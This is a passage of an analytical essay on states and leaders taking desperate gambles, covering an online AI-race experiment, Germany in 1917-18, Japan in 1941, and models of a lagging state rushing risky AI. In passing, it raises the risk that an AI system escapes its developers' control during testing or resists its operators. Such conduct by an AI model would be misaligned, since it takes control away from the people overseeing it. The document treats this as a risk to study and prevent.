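Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment more directly relevant to AI, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player received 2.4 points and the other received 0.6. If both chose Unsafe they received 2 points each, and if both chose Safe they received 1 point each. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had taken more steps then won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got half each.

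At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race could not suffer a setback, however often he had chosen Unsafe.

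A single Unsafe choice could decide the race. In a race of nine rounds, the expected number, a player who chose Unsafe once would beat an opponent who always chose Safe by half a step. The winner would receive about 103 points on average if the maximum risk was 60%, or 99 if it was 90%. If both players always chose Safe, each would receive 59. Players therefore had a strong reason to get slightly ahead even when the maximum risk was high, but they did badly if both kept choosing Unsafe.

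| Maximum risk | Expected points each, both always Safe | Expected points each, both always Unsafe | How often participants chose Unsafe after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would choose Safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe almost equally often in the two groups. The researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and the gamble participants picked did not predict their behaviour in the race.

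They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people had not behaved as their original model predicted. People in this group chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for participants' characteristics.

### Falling behind, or following the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other explanations. Their main regressions used 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so its results are better treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment than as confirmed effects.

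In their fullest model, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 57% of the time if he were one step further behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the model controlled for what the player had done in the first round. Without that control, the reduction was 0.238 and was not significant (p = 0.113). In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, it was 0.286 (p = 0.064). The three estimates are similar, but none is strong evidence.

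The effect also seems to have depended on the player's previous choice. After an Unsafe choice, the coefficients imply that being further ahead made another one more likely. In a simpler model that assumed race position had the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

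But a real effect of falling behind might not show up in the simpler model. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so people who are inclined to choose it will often be ahead and will often choose it again. Controlling for the first-round choice only partly solves this problem. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start, so that their position did not depend on their earlier choices.

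The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. In the fullest model, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time did so about 65% of the time if the rival had just chosen it (p = 0.002). Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two players who both take many risks will seem to be copying each other. In a model that allowed each pair its own typical level of risk, the coefficient fell by about half, to just short of significance (p = 0.057). Players who were not behind could also match a rival's Unsafe choice, either to protect a lead or because they thought it fair.

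### How far the comparison with a state goes

The players in this experiment were in a similar position to a state in a technological race. They could see a rival moving ahead, the winner got nearly all the reward, the faster option was more dangerous, nobody knew when the race would end, and no higher authority could stop them.

But a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and they might have chosen it more often if their rivals had shared the damage.

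The rules also protected losers from their Unsafe choices, which could hurt a player only if he caught up. A government that rushed out a dangerous AI system could suffer an accident while still in second place. With a 90% maximum, losing could be better than winning. If one player always chose Unsafe and the other did so in every round except the first, the loser could expect about 17 points and the winner about 12, so a trailing player in that position had no reason to try to catch up.

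The stakes were small as well. Participants spent about 20 minutes on the study and could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. Fund managers and weightlifters have careers at stake, but they usually lose a bonus or a medal when a gamble fails. None of these studies can show how people would act if failure might kill many of their fellow citizens.

The players were also anonymous and could not negotiate, inspect each other's work or build a reputation that would matter after the game. They had no institutions around them, whereas a government has officials who might object to a dangerous plan, though it may also have generals or companies pressing for one. Both players could always move at the same speed, but a state short of chips might remain slower even if it accepted more danger.

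Finally, players knew exactly what their rival had just done and how large their own risk was, whereas governments have to estimate both, often from secret or unreliable information. If a rival's conduct matters as much as the experiment suggests, a false report that the other side had abandoned its safety tests could have the same effect as a true one.

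## Leaders facing defeat in war, and Japan's decision of 1941

If even a modest defeat would ruin a wartime leader, he may keep fighting and risk total defeat, even though peace would be better for his country. A whole state can also face a choice between slow decline and a dangerous war, as Japan did in 1941. In that case, the leader's personal fate explains less of the decision to fight.

### Judging a leader by the outcome

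In Downs and Rocke's model, citizens know less than their leader, so they cannot tell a sensible decision that turned out badly from a reckless one. They therefore decide whether to keep him based on how the war ends. Removing leaders who lose discourages foolish wars, but it also punishes some leaders who made the best available decision and had bad luck, and it gives a leader who is already losing a reason to keep fighting.

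Suppose that a country making peace today would lose 20, on a scale that combines lives, money and territory. If it fights on, it has a 20% chance of winning with total losses of 10, and otherwise it is defeated with total losses of 50. Fighting on therefore means an average loss of 42, so well-informed citizens would choose peace. But the leader would certainly be removed if he made peace, and would have a 20% chance of staying in office if he fought on. The citizens could promise to forgive leaders who admit defeat, but the promise would also protect leaders who start wars recklessly.

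Even the well-informed citizens in Goemans and Fey's model cannot commit in advance to keeping a leader who loses. Suppose 200 people decide whether he stays, and each supports him with a probability equal to the share of the disputed territory or wealth that the country wins. He is almost certain to have a majority if the country gets 60%, but his chance is about 0.2% if it gets 40%.

A leader might expect a 40% share, which would leave him almost no chance of keeping office. If he could take a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a 60% share and a one-third chance of total defeat, the average share would still be 40%, but his chance of keeping office would rise to about 67%. He would do better to gamble even if the chance of success were only 30%, although the country's average share would fall to 18%. A leader expecting a 60% share would refuse both gambles.

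The winning side can sometimes prevent a gamble by offering better terms. Suppose the winning leader needs half of what is in dispute to stay in office. If the losing leader needs only 40%, they can agree on a division that keeps both in office. If he needs two-thirds, no division can do that, and the winning leader does better to withhold concessions and let him gamble. Goemans and Fey prove that, with enough supporters on each side, the outcome of their model depends on which side's supporters care more about the war. The winning side makes concessions to prevent a gamble only if its own supporters care more.

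### Which leaders expect punishment

A leader who loses a war may stay in power, lose office, or lose office and then suffer exile, imprisonment or death. Goemans (2000) drew this distinction in *Fighting for Survival* and argued that a leader's likely fate depends on both the scale of the defeat and the type of regime.

A dictator can often use repression to survive a modest defeat. A democratic leader will probably lose office but usually faces no further punishment. Goemans's book *War and Punishment* describes an intermediate type, the mixed regime, in which several groups compete for power while much of the population has no access to it. Leaders of mixed regimes repress enough people to make dangerous enemies, but may not have enough control to survive even a modest defeat.

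To see how this affects the decision to fight on, suppose that a leader suffers a loss of 1 if he only loses office, and a total loss of 5 if he is then exiled, imprisoned or killed. He can accept a modest defeat now or continue the war, with a 25% chance of victory and a 75% chance of disaster. Assume that disaster leads to the loss of 5 for every kind of leader.

| Regime | Leader's cost if he accepts a modest defeat | Leader's average cost if he fights on | Better for the leader |
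|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 0 | 3.75 | Accept defeat |
| Democracy | 1 | 3.75 | Accept defeat |
| Mixed regime | 5 | 3.75 | Fight on |

The democratic leader's choice depends on that last assumption. If he expected to lose only his office even after a disaster, his average loss from fighting on would be 0.75, and he would have the same reason to continue that the leader in Downs and Rocke's model has.

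### Germany in 1917 and 1918

Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. German leaders had concluded as early as November 1914 that they could not defeat the alliance against them while it held together. By late 1916 the generals expected to lose a long war.

The landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated Germany's regime thought that even a draw would be dangerous. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the old elite refused to share power with them. The elite hoped to reward the population with conquered land and to make Germany's enemies pay for the war. Without these gains, the government would have to raise taxes and might face a revolution. Britain's leaders could offer political reform instead, and in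 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

On 19 December 1916 the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, publicly demanded full reparations and the removal of Prussia's "military caste". British leaders knew that Germany would reject these terms and that a submarine campaign might follow.

Unrestricted submarine warfare might force Britain to negotiate, but would probably also bring the United States into the war. Germany's ambassador in Washington repeatedly warned of this. The military commanders played down the danger to politicians, but after a private meeting on 8 January, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg noted that they expected war with America. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him where Germany would be by autumn if it did not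 use its submarines.

Other explanations fit less well. Germany was probably not trying to show its resolve, because it had started similar campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and stopped both under pressure from neutral countries. It also doesn't seem to have acted mainly out of distrust of its enemies' promises, because in late 1916 it was willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions, which would have left Germany less able to resist a future attack.

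It is less clear that the commanders expected the campaign to make the average outcome worse. The naval chief, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, had predicted that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. If he believed this, he was overconfident rather than knowingly accepting a bad bet. The submarines exceeded his target in April 1917, the month the United States declared war, but Britain organized convoys and kept fighting. Some of the evidence comes from memoirs that Ludendorff, Bethmann Hollweg and others published after the defeat, when they had reputations to defend.

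Bethmann Hollweg may have accepted the submarine campaign to avoid immediate dismissal by its supporters, rather than later removal after a lost war. One member of parliament wrote in his diary in December 1916 that the chancellor's days were numbered unless he gave way on submarines. Bethmann Hollweg lost his post in July 1917 anyway.

Russia's collapse gave Germany another opportunity. In March 1918 Erich Ludendorff, Hindenburg's deputy, attacked in France with divisions from the eastern front, hoping to win before the Americans arrived in large numbers. Prince Max of Baden later recalled that when he asked what would happen if the attack failed, Ludendorff replied that Germany would have to perish. His answer shows that he cared little whether defeat was modest or ruinous, though the difference mattered a great deal to the population. The attack failed, and in November a revolution overthrew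 the monarchy.

### Evidence from many wars

In his statistical comparison, Goemans found that wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides when the loser was a mixed regime. This fits his theory, but mixed regimes may also have fought longer because they were stronger, had better allies or faced harsher terms. A long war can also make people angrier at their leader, so the punishment a leader expects may result from a long war as well as prolong it.

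Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, compares culpable leaders with others, using data on 396 leaders in 85 wars. She calls a leader culpable if he was in charge when the war began, or if he took over during the war from a culpable leader with whom he had political ties. Culpable leaders achieved better results than others, and citizens were more willing to punish them for losing. Croco, in *Peace at What Price*, argues that it is therefore better to study individual leaders than to group them by regime.

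Gambles with poor average returns should lead to worse results on average, yet culpable leaders did better. They may have fought harder because they had more to lose, but they may also have started wars they expected to win, while other leaders inherited wars that were already going badly. Gambling should also have made culpable leaders' results more extreme in both directions. Prorok found this pattern in civil wars between 1980 and 2010, where culpable leaders prolonged losing wars and their wars were more likely to end in either a major victory or a total defeat. This evidence is not conclusive, because a leader who refuses to compromise will also have fewer moderate outcomes.

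Fear of losing office does not always lead to aggression. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found in 2003 that leaders at greater risk of removal were less likely to start an international crisis. In later work, they found that the risk of a coup or revolt made conflict more likely, but the risk of losing an election did not. These studies concern starting conflicts rather than ending them, but they support Goemans's view that a leader's fate after leaving office matters as well as his chance of staying in it.

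Some leaders can also reduce their punishment by blaming someone else. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing leader replaced his foreign minister. They suggest that the dismissal lets him concede without taking all the blame, although a leader who has already decided to make peace might appoint a new minister to negotiate it. They did not test whether leaders who did this were more likely to stay in office.

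Data on leaders' punishments are also incomplete. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza's data set covers leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and records what had happened to each leader one year after he left office. Tojo Hideki, Japan's prime minister when it attacked Pearl Harbor, resigned in July 1944 and was still free a year later. The Allies arrested him in September 1945 and hanged him in 1948. Researchers who used only this record would miss his punishment. In addition, no data set can directly show what a leader expected when he decided to keep fighting.

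### Letting a leader leave safely

If a leader keeps fighting because he expects prison or death, an offer of safe exile might persuade him to stop. In the example above, the leader of a mixed regime preferred an average penalty of 3.75 to a certain penalty of 5. If exile were a penalty of only 2, he should accept it. But the offer has to expire if he continues the war. If he could still go into exile after a disaster, his average penalty for fighting on would be only 1.5, and he would keep gambling. An amnesty at home works the same way.

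The 1998 arrest of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, made exile look less safe. British police detained him in London over crimes committed under his rule, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes. Krcmaric studied how other leaders responded. Before 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities were about as likely as others to go into exile, and their civil wars lasted about as long. Afterwards they were less likely to leave, and their wars lasted longer.

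Pinochet's arrest had little to do with the course of other countries' civil wars, so reverse causation is unlikely. But governments also agreed to create the International Criminal Court in 1998, so the change may reflect wider fear of prosecution rather than one arrest. Either way, a host country's promise of refuge may not last. Charles Taylor left Liberia for Nigeria in 2003 under such a promise, but Nigeria gave him up in 2006 and he went on trial for war crimes.

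Safe exile also has drawbacks for the country the leader leaves. *I'll Be Back* compared leaders who escaped into exile with leaders who died violently, and found a link between exile and later instability at home. It also examined civil conflicts, coups and protests across countries, with similar results. Downs and Rocke's argument also implies that leaders who can count on a comfortable retirement have less reason to avoid starting reckless wars.

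### Japan under the oil embargo

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Britain and the Netherlands, which controlled the other main oil supplies within Japan's reach, imposed similar restrictions.

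At the end of July the head of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's oil would last two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. He recommended attacking soon, but said he was not certain that Japan could win. In October he told colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour.

Suzuki Teiichi, who ran the government's Planning Board, presented an oil forecast to the emperor and senior leaders on 5 November. He forecast that Japan would have 8.4 million kilolitres in December, of which it had to keep 1.5 million in reserve.

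| Million kilolitres | First year of war | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable stock at the start | 6.90 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| Domestic and synthetic oil | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Oil from conquered territory | 0.30 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Oil used | 5.20 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Usable stock at the end | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Japan would nearly run out of oil by the end of the second year even if it captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, repaired them and shipped their output home as planned. Without that oil, the usable stock would be gone about six months earlier. The forecast also left little room for heavier fighting or lost tankers.

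Few leaders claimed to know how Japan would win a long war. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned in 1940 that he could promise success for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. In August 1941 young officials and officers at the government's Total War Research Institute simulated the conflict and concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo, then army minister, replied that wars did not go according to plan, and that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904. The plan the leadership approved in November relied on Germany and Italy to help defeat Britain, after which the Americans might lose the will to keep fighting.

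The leaders considered several alternatives. They could have met the American demand to withdraw from China, but Tojo argued that this would throw away the results of four years of war and endanger Japan's control of Manchuria and Korea. They could have endured the embargo and built more synthetic oil plants, but Suzuki thought the plants would take too long, and Nagano feared that the United States might attack later, when the fleet had no fuel. They could have attacked only the British and Dutch colonies, but the navy objected that American forces in the Philippines could then cut the route to the oil.

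On 1 November Japan's leaders debated whether to endure the embargo, go to war immediately, or prepare for war while negotiating until a deadline. The finance and foreign ministers pressed the others to explain why Japan could not wait, but the leaders chose to prepare for war and set the deadline at the end of the month. They made the final decision for war on 1 December.

### A gamble or a preventive war?

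Much of this looks like gambling for resurrection. The leaders thought Japan's present course would end in defeat, so they chose a war that offered some chance of escape, though many of them doubted they could win it. Tojo warned on 5 November that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. Nagano had compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline unless he had a dangerous operation that might save him.

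But Japan did not have a bank owner's limited liability. Giving up its gains in China would have been a serious loss, yet the country would have kept its government, its navy and probably its older colonies. Instead, about three million Japanese died in the wars of 1937 to 1945, and the country lost its empire and was occupied. Defeat was far worse for the population than a negotiated retreat would have been. The leaders could treat the two outcomes as similar only if they cared far more about the empire and their own institutions than about the population, or if they found the sure loss from a retreat unbearable, as prospect theory would predict.

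Personal stakes probably made retreat harder. Hirohito said after the war that a coup might have followed if he had blocked the attack. The navy had for years justified its budgets by preparing to fight the United States, so its leaders were reluctant to admit they could not win. However, no single leader faced the choice Goemans describes, between certain punishment after a modest defeat and a chance of survival through war. Konoe Fumimaro, the prime minister who had tried to negotiate, simply resigned in October. Goemans and Fey suggest that their model might explain the road to Pearl Harbor, but they do not examine how Japan's leaders expected to keep or lose office.

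The main alternative explanation is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell attributes this to the rising side's inability to promise credibly that it won't exploit its future strength. Such an attack need not be a gamble, since a state that is still ahead may have good odds of winning now and expect worse odds later.

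Japan had reason to think this way. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American tonnage in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, as new American ships entered service. In September Nagano reminded the emperor and his ministers of Osaka Castle. Its defenders made peace in the winter of 1614, lost their moats as a result, and fell to the same enemy the following summer.

Japan's last proposal to Washington is evidence against a purely preventive motive. On 20 November it offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States restored the oil supply and stopped obstructing a settlement in China. The fleet that was about to sail for Pearl Harbor had orders to turn back if the negotiations succeeded. The deal would not have slowed American shipbuilding, so we would not expect a government determined to fight before the balance shifted to offer it. Japan might have broken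 the agreement later, but the proposal suggests it would have postponed the war if it could have kept both its oil and its position in China.

The two explanations also overlap, because Japan's expected decline made its present course look like defeat. The poor odds made the war a gamble, while the shift in naval power and the embargo explain its timing. An embargo on something a country stores and uses up, such as oil, sets a visible deadline, unlike chip export controls, which mainly limit future purchases. Japan's leaders felt they could not wait for better information about the war in Europe, although their plan depended on a German victory. The Soviet army began its counteroffensive outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

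## The argument applied to a state losing the AI race

Some writers fear that a state falling behind in AI would reason as Japan's leaders did in 1941. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that a military developer might deploy its technology "in a desperate attempt to overthrow their competitors by force". The full argument has five premises:

1. Losing the race would be very costly for the laggard.
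2. The people who decide would not bear enough of the cost of a failed gamble to deter them.
3. A riskier course would raise the laggard's chance of winning.
4. No safer option would do as well.
5. Nobody would stop the laggard, or compensate it for holding back.

Governments affect what decision-makers would lose if a gamble failed, and who could overrule them, more than the technology does. But first we need to know how much a state that is behind must fear defeat before a gamble makes sense.

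### When the gamble is worth taking

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing to use a risky technology first. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a shared disaster, in which one side's technology harms both, is worth −1. They call e, which measures how bad losing is, "enmity". It lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather see its rival win than suffer the disaster.

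Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it is careful. It could instead take a gamble that wins with probability w, causes a shared disaster with probability d, and otherwise leaves it in second place. Being careful is worth −e, while the gamble is worth

−d − (1 − w − d)e

on average. The gamble is better when

e > d/(w + d).

The gamble changes the result only if it ends in victory or disaster, and d/(w + d) is the share of those cases that end in disaster. If w is 0.2 and d is 0.1, the laggard should gamble when it considers defeat more than 0.33 times as bad as disaster. If w is 0.02 and d stays the same, the threshold rises to 0.83, so the laggard would have to consider defeat nearly as bad as disaster.

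Even a small chance of winning safely makes the gamble less attractive. If the careful course wins with probability p, the threshold becomes d/(w + d − p). For the first gamble, a 5% chance of winning safely raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.40, and a 10% chance raises it to 0.50.

The rival might also cause a disaster after it wins. If the probability of this is r, the laggard's expected harm from being careful is r + (1 − r)e instead of e. A laggard that puts the harm of losing at e = 0.3 would refuse the first gamble if it trusted its rival to be safe. If r is 0.1, however, the expected harm from being careful rises to 0.37 and the gamble becomes worth taking. Stafford and colleagues point out that a state may deploy early partly to prevent its rival from cutting corners. Yet the gamble makes a disaster more likely overall. The risk is 10% if the laggard is careful and 17% if it gambles,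 because the gamble adds a 10% risk of its own and the laggard still faces the rival's 10% in the 70% of cases where the gamble fails without causing a disaster.

The argument so far assumes that the rival keeps building. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models two sides that can each either pause or build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. A side that pauses alongside its rival does not lose, so it has a reason to build only if the prize outweighs the danger. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side gains by breaking a joint pause when building carries more than a 10% risk of disaster. That threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be. But a side that expects its rival to build still does better to build too, so a state that is behind could gamble because it wrongly believes that the leader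 will never stop.

### Whether a worse disaster deters more

Under the condition above, a worse disaster should be a stronger deterrent because it makes defeat look milder in comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues, however, that the size of the disaster makes no difference in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work.

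Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, that deploying it costs 10, and that either side's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. The side that deploys first can expect 90 from the prize, minus 100 for the risk of disaster and 10 for deployment, or −20 in total. The side that waits can expect −100, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0, but each would rather go first than second. Going first is better by 80 however large the disaster is, because the expected damage is the same for both sides. Tan calls such cases, where deploying makes sense only because the rival otherwise would, the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In large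 enough markets, companies race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the stronger that state's reason to wait, whereas waiting offers no protection in Tan's AGI race.

But Tan's main model describes evenly matched rivals whose AI is equally safe, and it ends when one of them deploys. If a desperate laggard's gamble fails harmlessly, however, the leader can still cause a disaster later, so the two risks add up. A laggard that has shortened its tests will probably also have the more dangerous system. If its AGI had a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the leader's had a 10% chance, then by Tan's formula the laggard would gain from deploying first only if its loss from a disaster were less than 700, so a large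 enough disaster would again deter it.

A laggard that thought its rival was the careless one would draw the opposite conclusion, because the worse the disaster, the more reason it would have to deploy first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and attributes the reasoning to the heads of several American AI companies. A government could easily believe the same about a foreign rival whose safety work it cannot inspect.

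### What could limit the laggard's loss

On the scale above, the cost of losing is 1 for an insolvent bank's owners, so any chance of success makes a gamble worth taking. A state lacks their limited liability, because its own people, economy and government would suffer in a shared disaster.

Some models of the AI race assume a limit on losses. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a risk-taker that suffers a disaster loses all its benefits from the race but keeps what it had before. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests language models in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, keeps the game's rule that protects losers from setbacks. Such a limit fits a company that can go bankrupt better than a government.

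An actor with no floor on its losses can still take too much risk, because it ignores the damage to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this matters for three competing AI companies. In an illustrative scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two ways of dividing that difference, and each company's neglect of the harm to the others accounts for the rest. If the risk at full speed is 25%, competition for the prize accounts for only 44%. These figures depend on assumptions about companies and are not forecasts, but they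 suggest that an actor with a great deal to lose can still rush.

A government might also behave as if it had a floor, for any of three reasons.

Its leaders might expect to fall from power if they came second. Suppose they give equal weight to their own fate and the country's. Defeat is a loss of 0.3 for the country but a loss of 1 for them, the same as a disaster, so they average the two to 0.65 and take the first gamble. If they see only a 20% chance that second place would remove them, the average falls to 0.25 and they refuse. Second place in AI is much harder for the public to see than a lost war, and a government can dispute it for years. Xi Jinping stayed in power while Chinese developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT after its release in November 2022. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reports that China's leaders responded with new confidence when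 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests another personal motive. A leader who thought superintelligence would cure ageing might believe that waiting would mean dying. The essay's author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about this.

Leaders might also underestimate the danger. If the real risk of disaster is 10% but they think it is 1%, the threshold for the first gamble falls from 0.33 to 0.05. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. But this mistake would make a winning state reckless too, so it is not really gambling for resurrection.

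Chinese leaders at least talk about the danger. In January 2026 Xi told party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control" (The Star, *Move fast, but obey the rules*, 2026). In June the premier, Li Qiang, warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" (ARY News, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, 2026). In July, at the World AI Conference, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). The June and July speeches were to international audiences, and "control" can mean political control as well as control over an AI system that resists its operators. The speeches are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they thought they were losing, but they make it less likely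 that these leaders dismiss the danger outright.

Finally, most of the harm might fall abroad. If a disaster hurt the laggard only half as much as a fully shared one, the threshold for the first gamble would fall to 0.17. Stafford and colleagues give the example of cyberweapons developed by the American government, which criminals stole and used around the world. But they also note that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the military rushed to adopt new aircraft. A state that hurriedly puts AI into its own armed forces and infrastructure would risk similar accidents at home. If each side's accidents hurt only itself, the laggard would also have no reason to deploy early to prevent its rival's accidents.

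The table compares these cases for a country whose cost of losing is 0.3.

| | Cost of second place to the decision-makers | Threshold if the gamble has a 20% chance of winning | Threshold if it has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, safe rival | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Rival has a 10% risk of causing disaster | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Leaders are sure to fall if they lose | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
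| Leaders think their own risk of disaster is 1% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Half the harm falls abroad | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Any one of these changes would make the better gamble worth taking, because the country was already close to taking it. None of them alone justifies the gamble with a 2% chance of winning. A laggard without a realistic chance of catching up would need several at once, or a much greater fear of defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might apply the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it. For such officials, the cost of losing is 1 or more, so they would gamble even without a floor.

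### Who could stop a reckless programme in China

The Chinese government could easily stop a company that took reckless risks against its wishes, at least once officials noticed. It has shown that it will intervene in the industry. In April 2026 it barred foreign investment in the AI project Manus, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), a news digest that cites TechNode. The digest also reports that China's internet regulator penalized three apps for breaking its rules on labelling AI-generated content.

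It is less clear that supervisors would recognize a dangerous system. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that the regulator's 2023 rules require developers to keep politically sensitive material out of training data and block prohibited output. A model could pass those checks and still be unsafe in other ways. A newer provision requires the state to strengthen risk prevention and security supervision while supporting AI innovation, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it creates no detailed duties. The legislature included an AI law in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft.

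China also has specialists who could raise the alarm. A separate report from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and calls itself the counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The association gives Chinese researchers a way to discuss catastrophic risks with foreign experts, but this does not give them the power to block a training run or a military project.

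The officials who would have to intervene are also under pressure to promote AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders have invited prominent developers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster. An official might look disloyal for delaying a promising system, but could defend approving it as following policy. American thrift regulators had a similar conflict when they were expected to promote the industry they supervised.

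The trade publication Compliance Week expects that Beijing would have agencies and trusted institutions test a very capable new model first, then offer the public a monitored service or a reduced version. It sees "little evidence of a halt" to development itself. This would reduce the danger of public misuse, but not the danger that the system escapes its developers' control during testing or that the state uses it in secret.

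Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would be harder to handle because a government cannot recall them once a company has published them. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to keep their models closed, although other reports indicated it was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models.

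If the party's leaders chose to gamble themselves, these supervisors could do little, because they answer to the party. Xi heads the party, the state and the armed forces, and no court or legislature can overrule him. His colleagues could object in private, as Japan's finance and foreign ministers did in 1941, but outsiders know little about such discussions. Concentrated power can also prevent a gamble. A leader who feared losing control of AI could stop a project that generals or companies wanted, whereas Japan's divided government found it hard to overrule the military. The decision therefore depends largely on what a few people believe about the danger and whether subordinates tell them bad news.

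Foreign governments also have some influence. According to the Asia Society, Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad. Other governments could try to cut off that access, which might prevent a large training run but not the hasty use of an existing model. Force would be much more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, but they think either might take that risk if the other seemed about to gain decisive superiority. They are also unsure whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme.

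Restraints could fail in a democracy too, because fear of losing can weaken them. If the United States fell behind, its courts, Congress and companies could resist a reckless programme, and its voters could remove the government. But Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration already cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes as a set of safety controls and audits with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

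## Whether the AI race is winner-take-all, and who believes it is

The first premise is that losing the race would leave a state much worse off. How much worse depends on what the winner gets and what the loser keeps. If second place is worth almost nothing, a state that is behind has little to lose by gambling.

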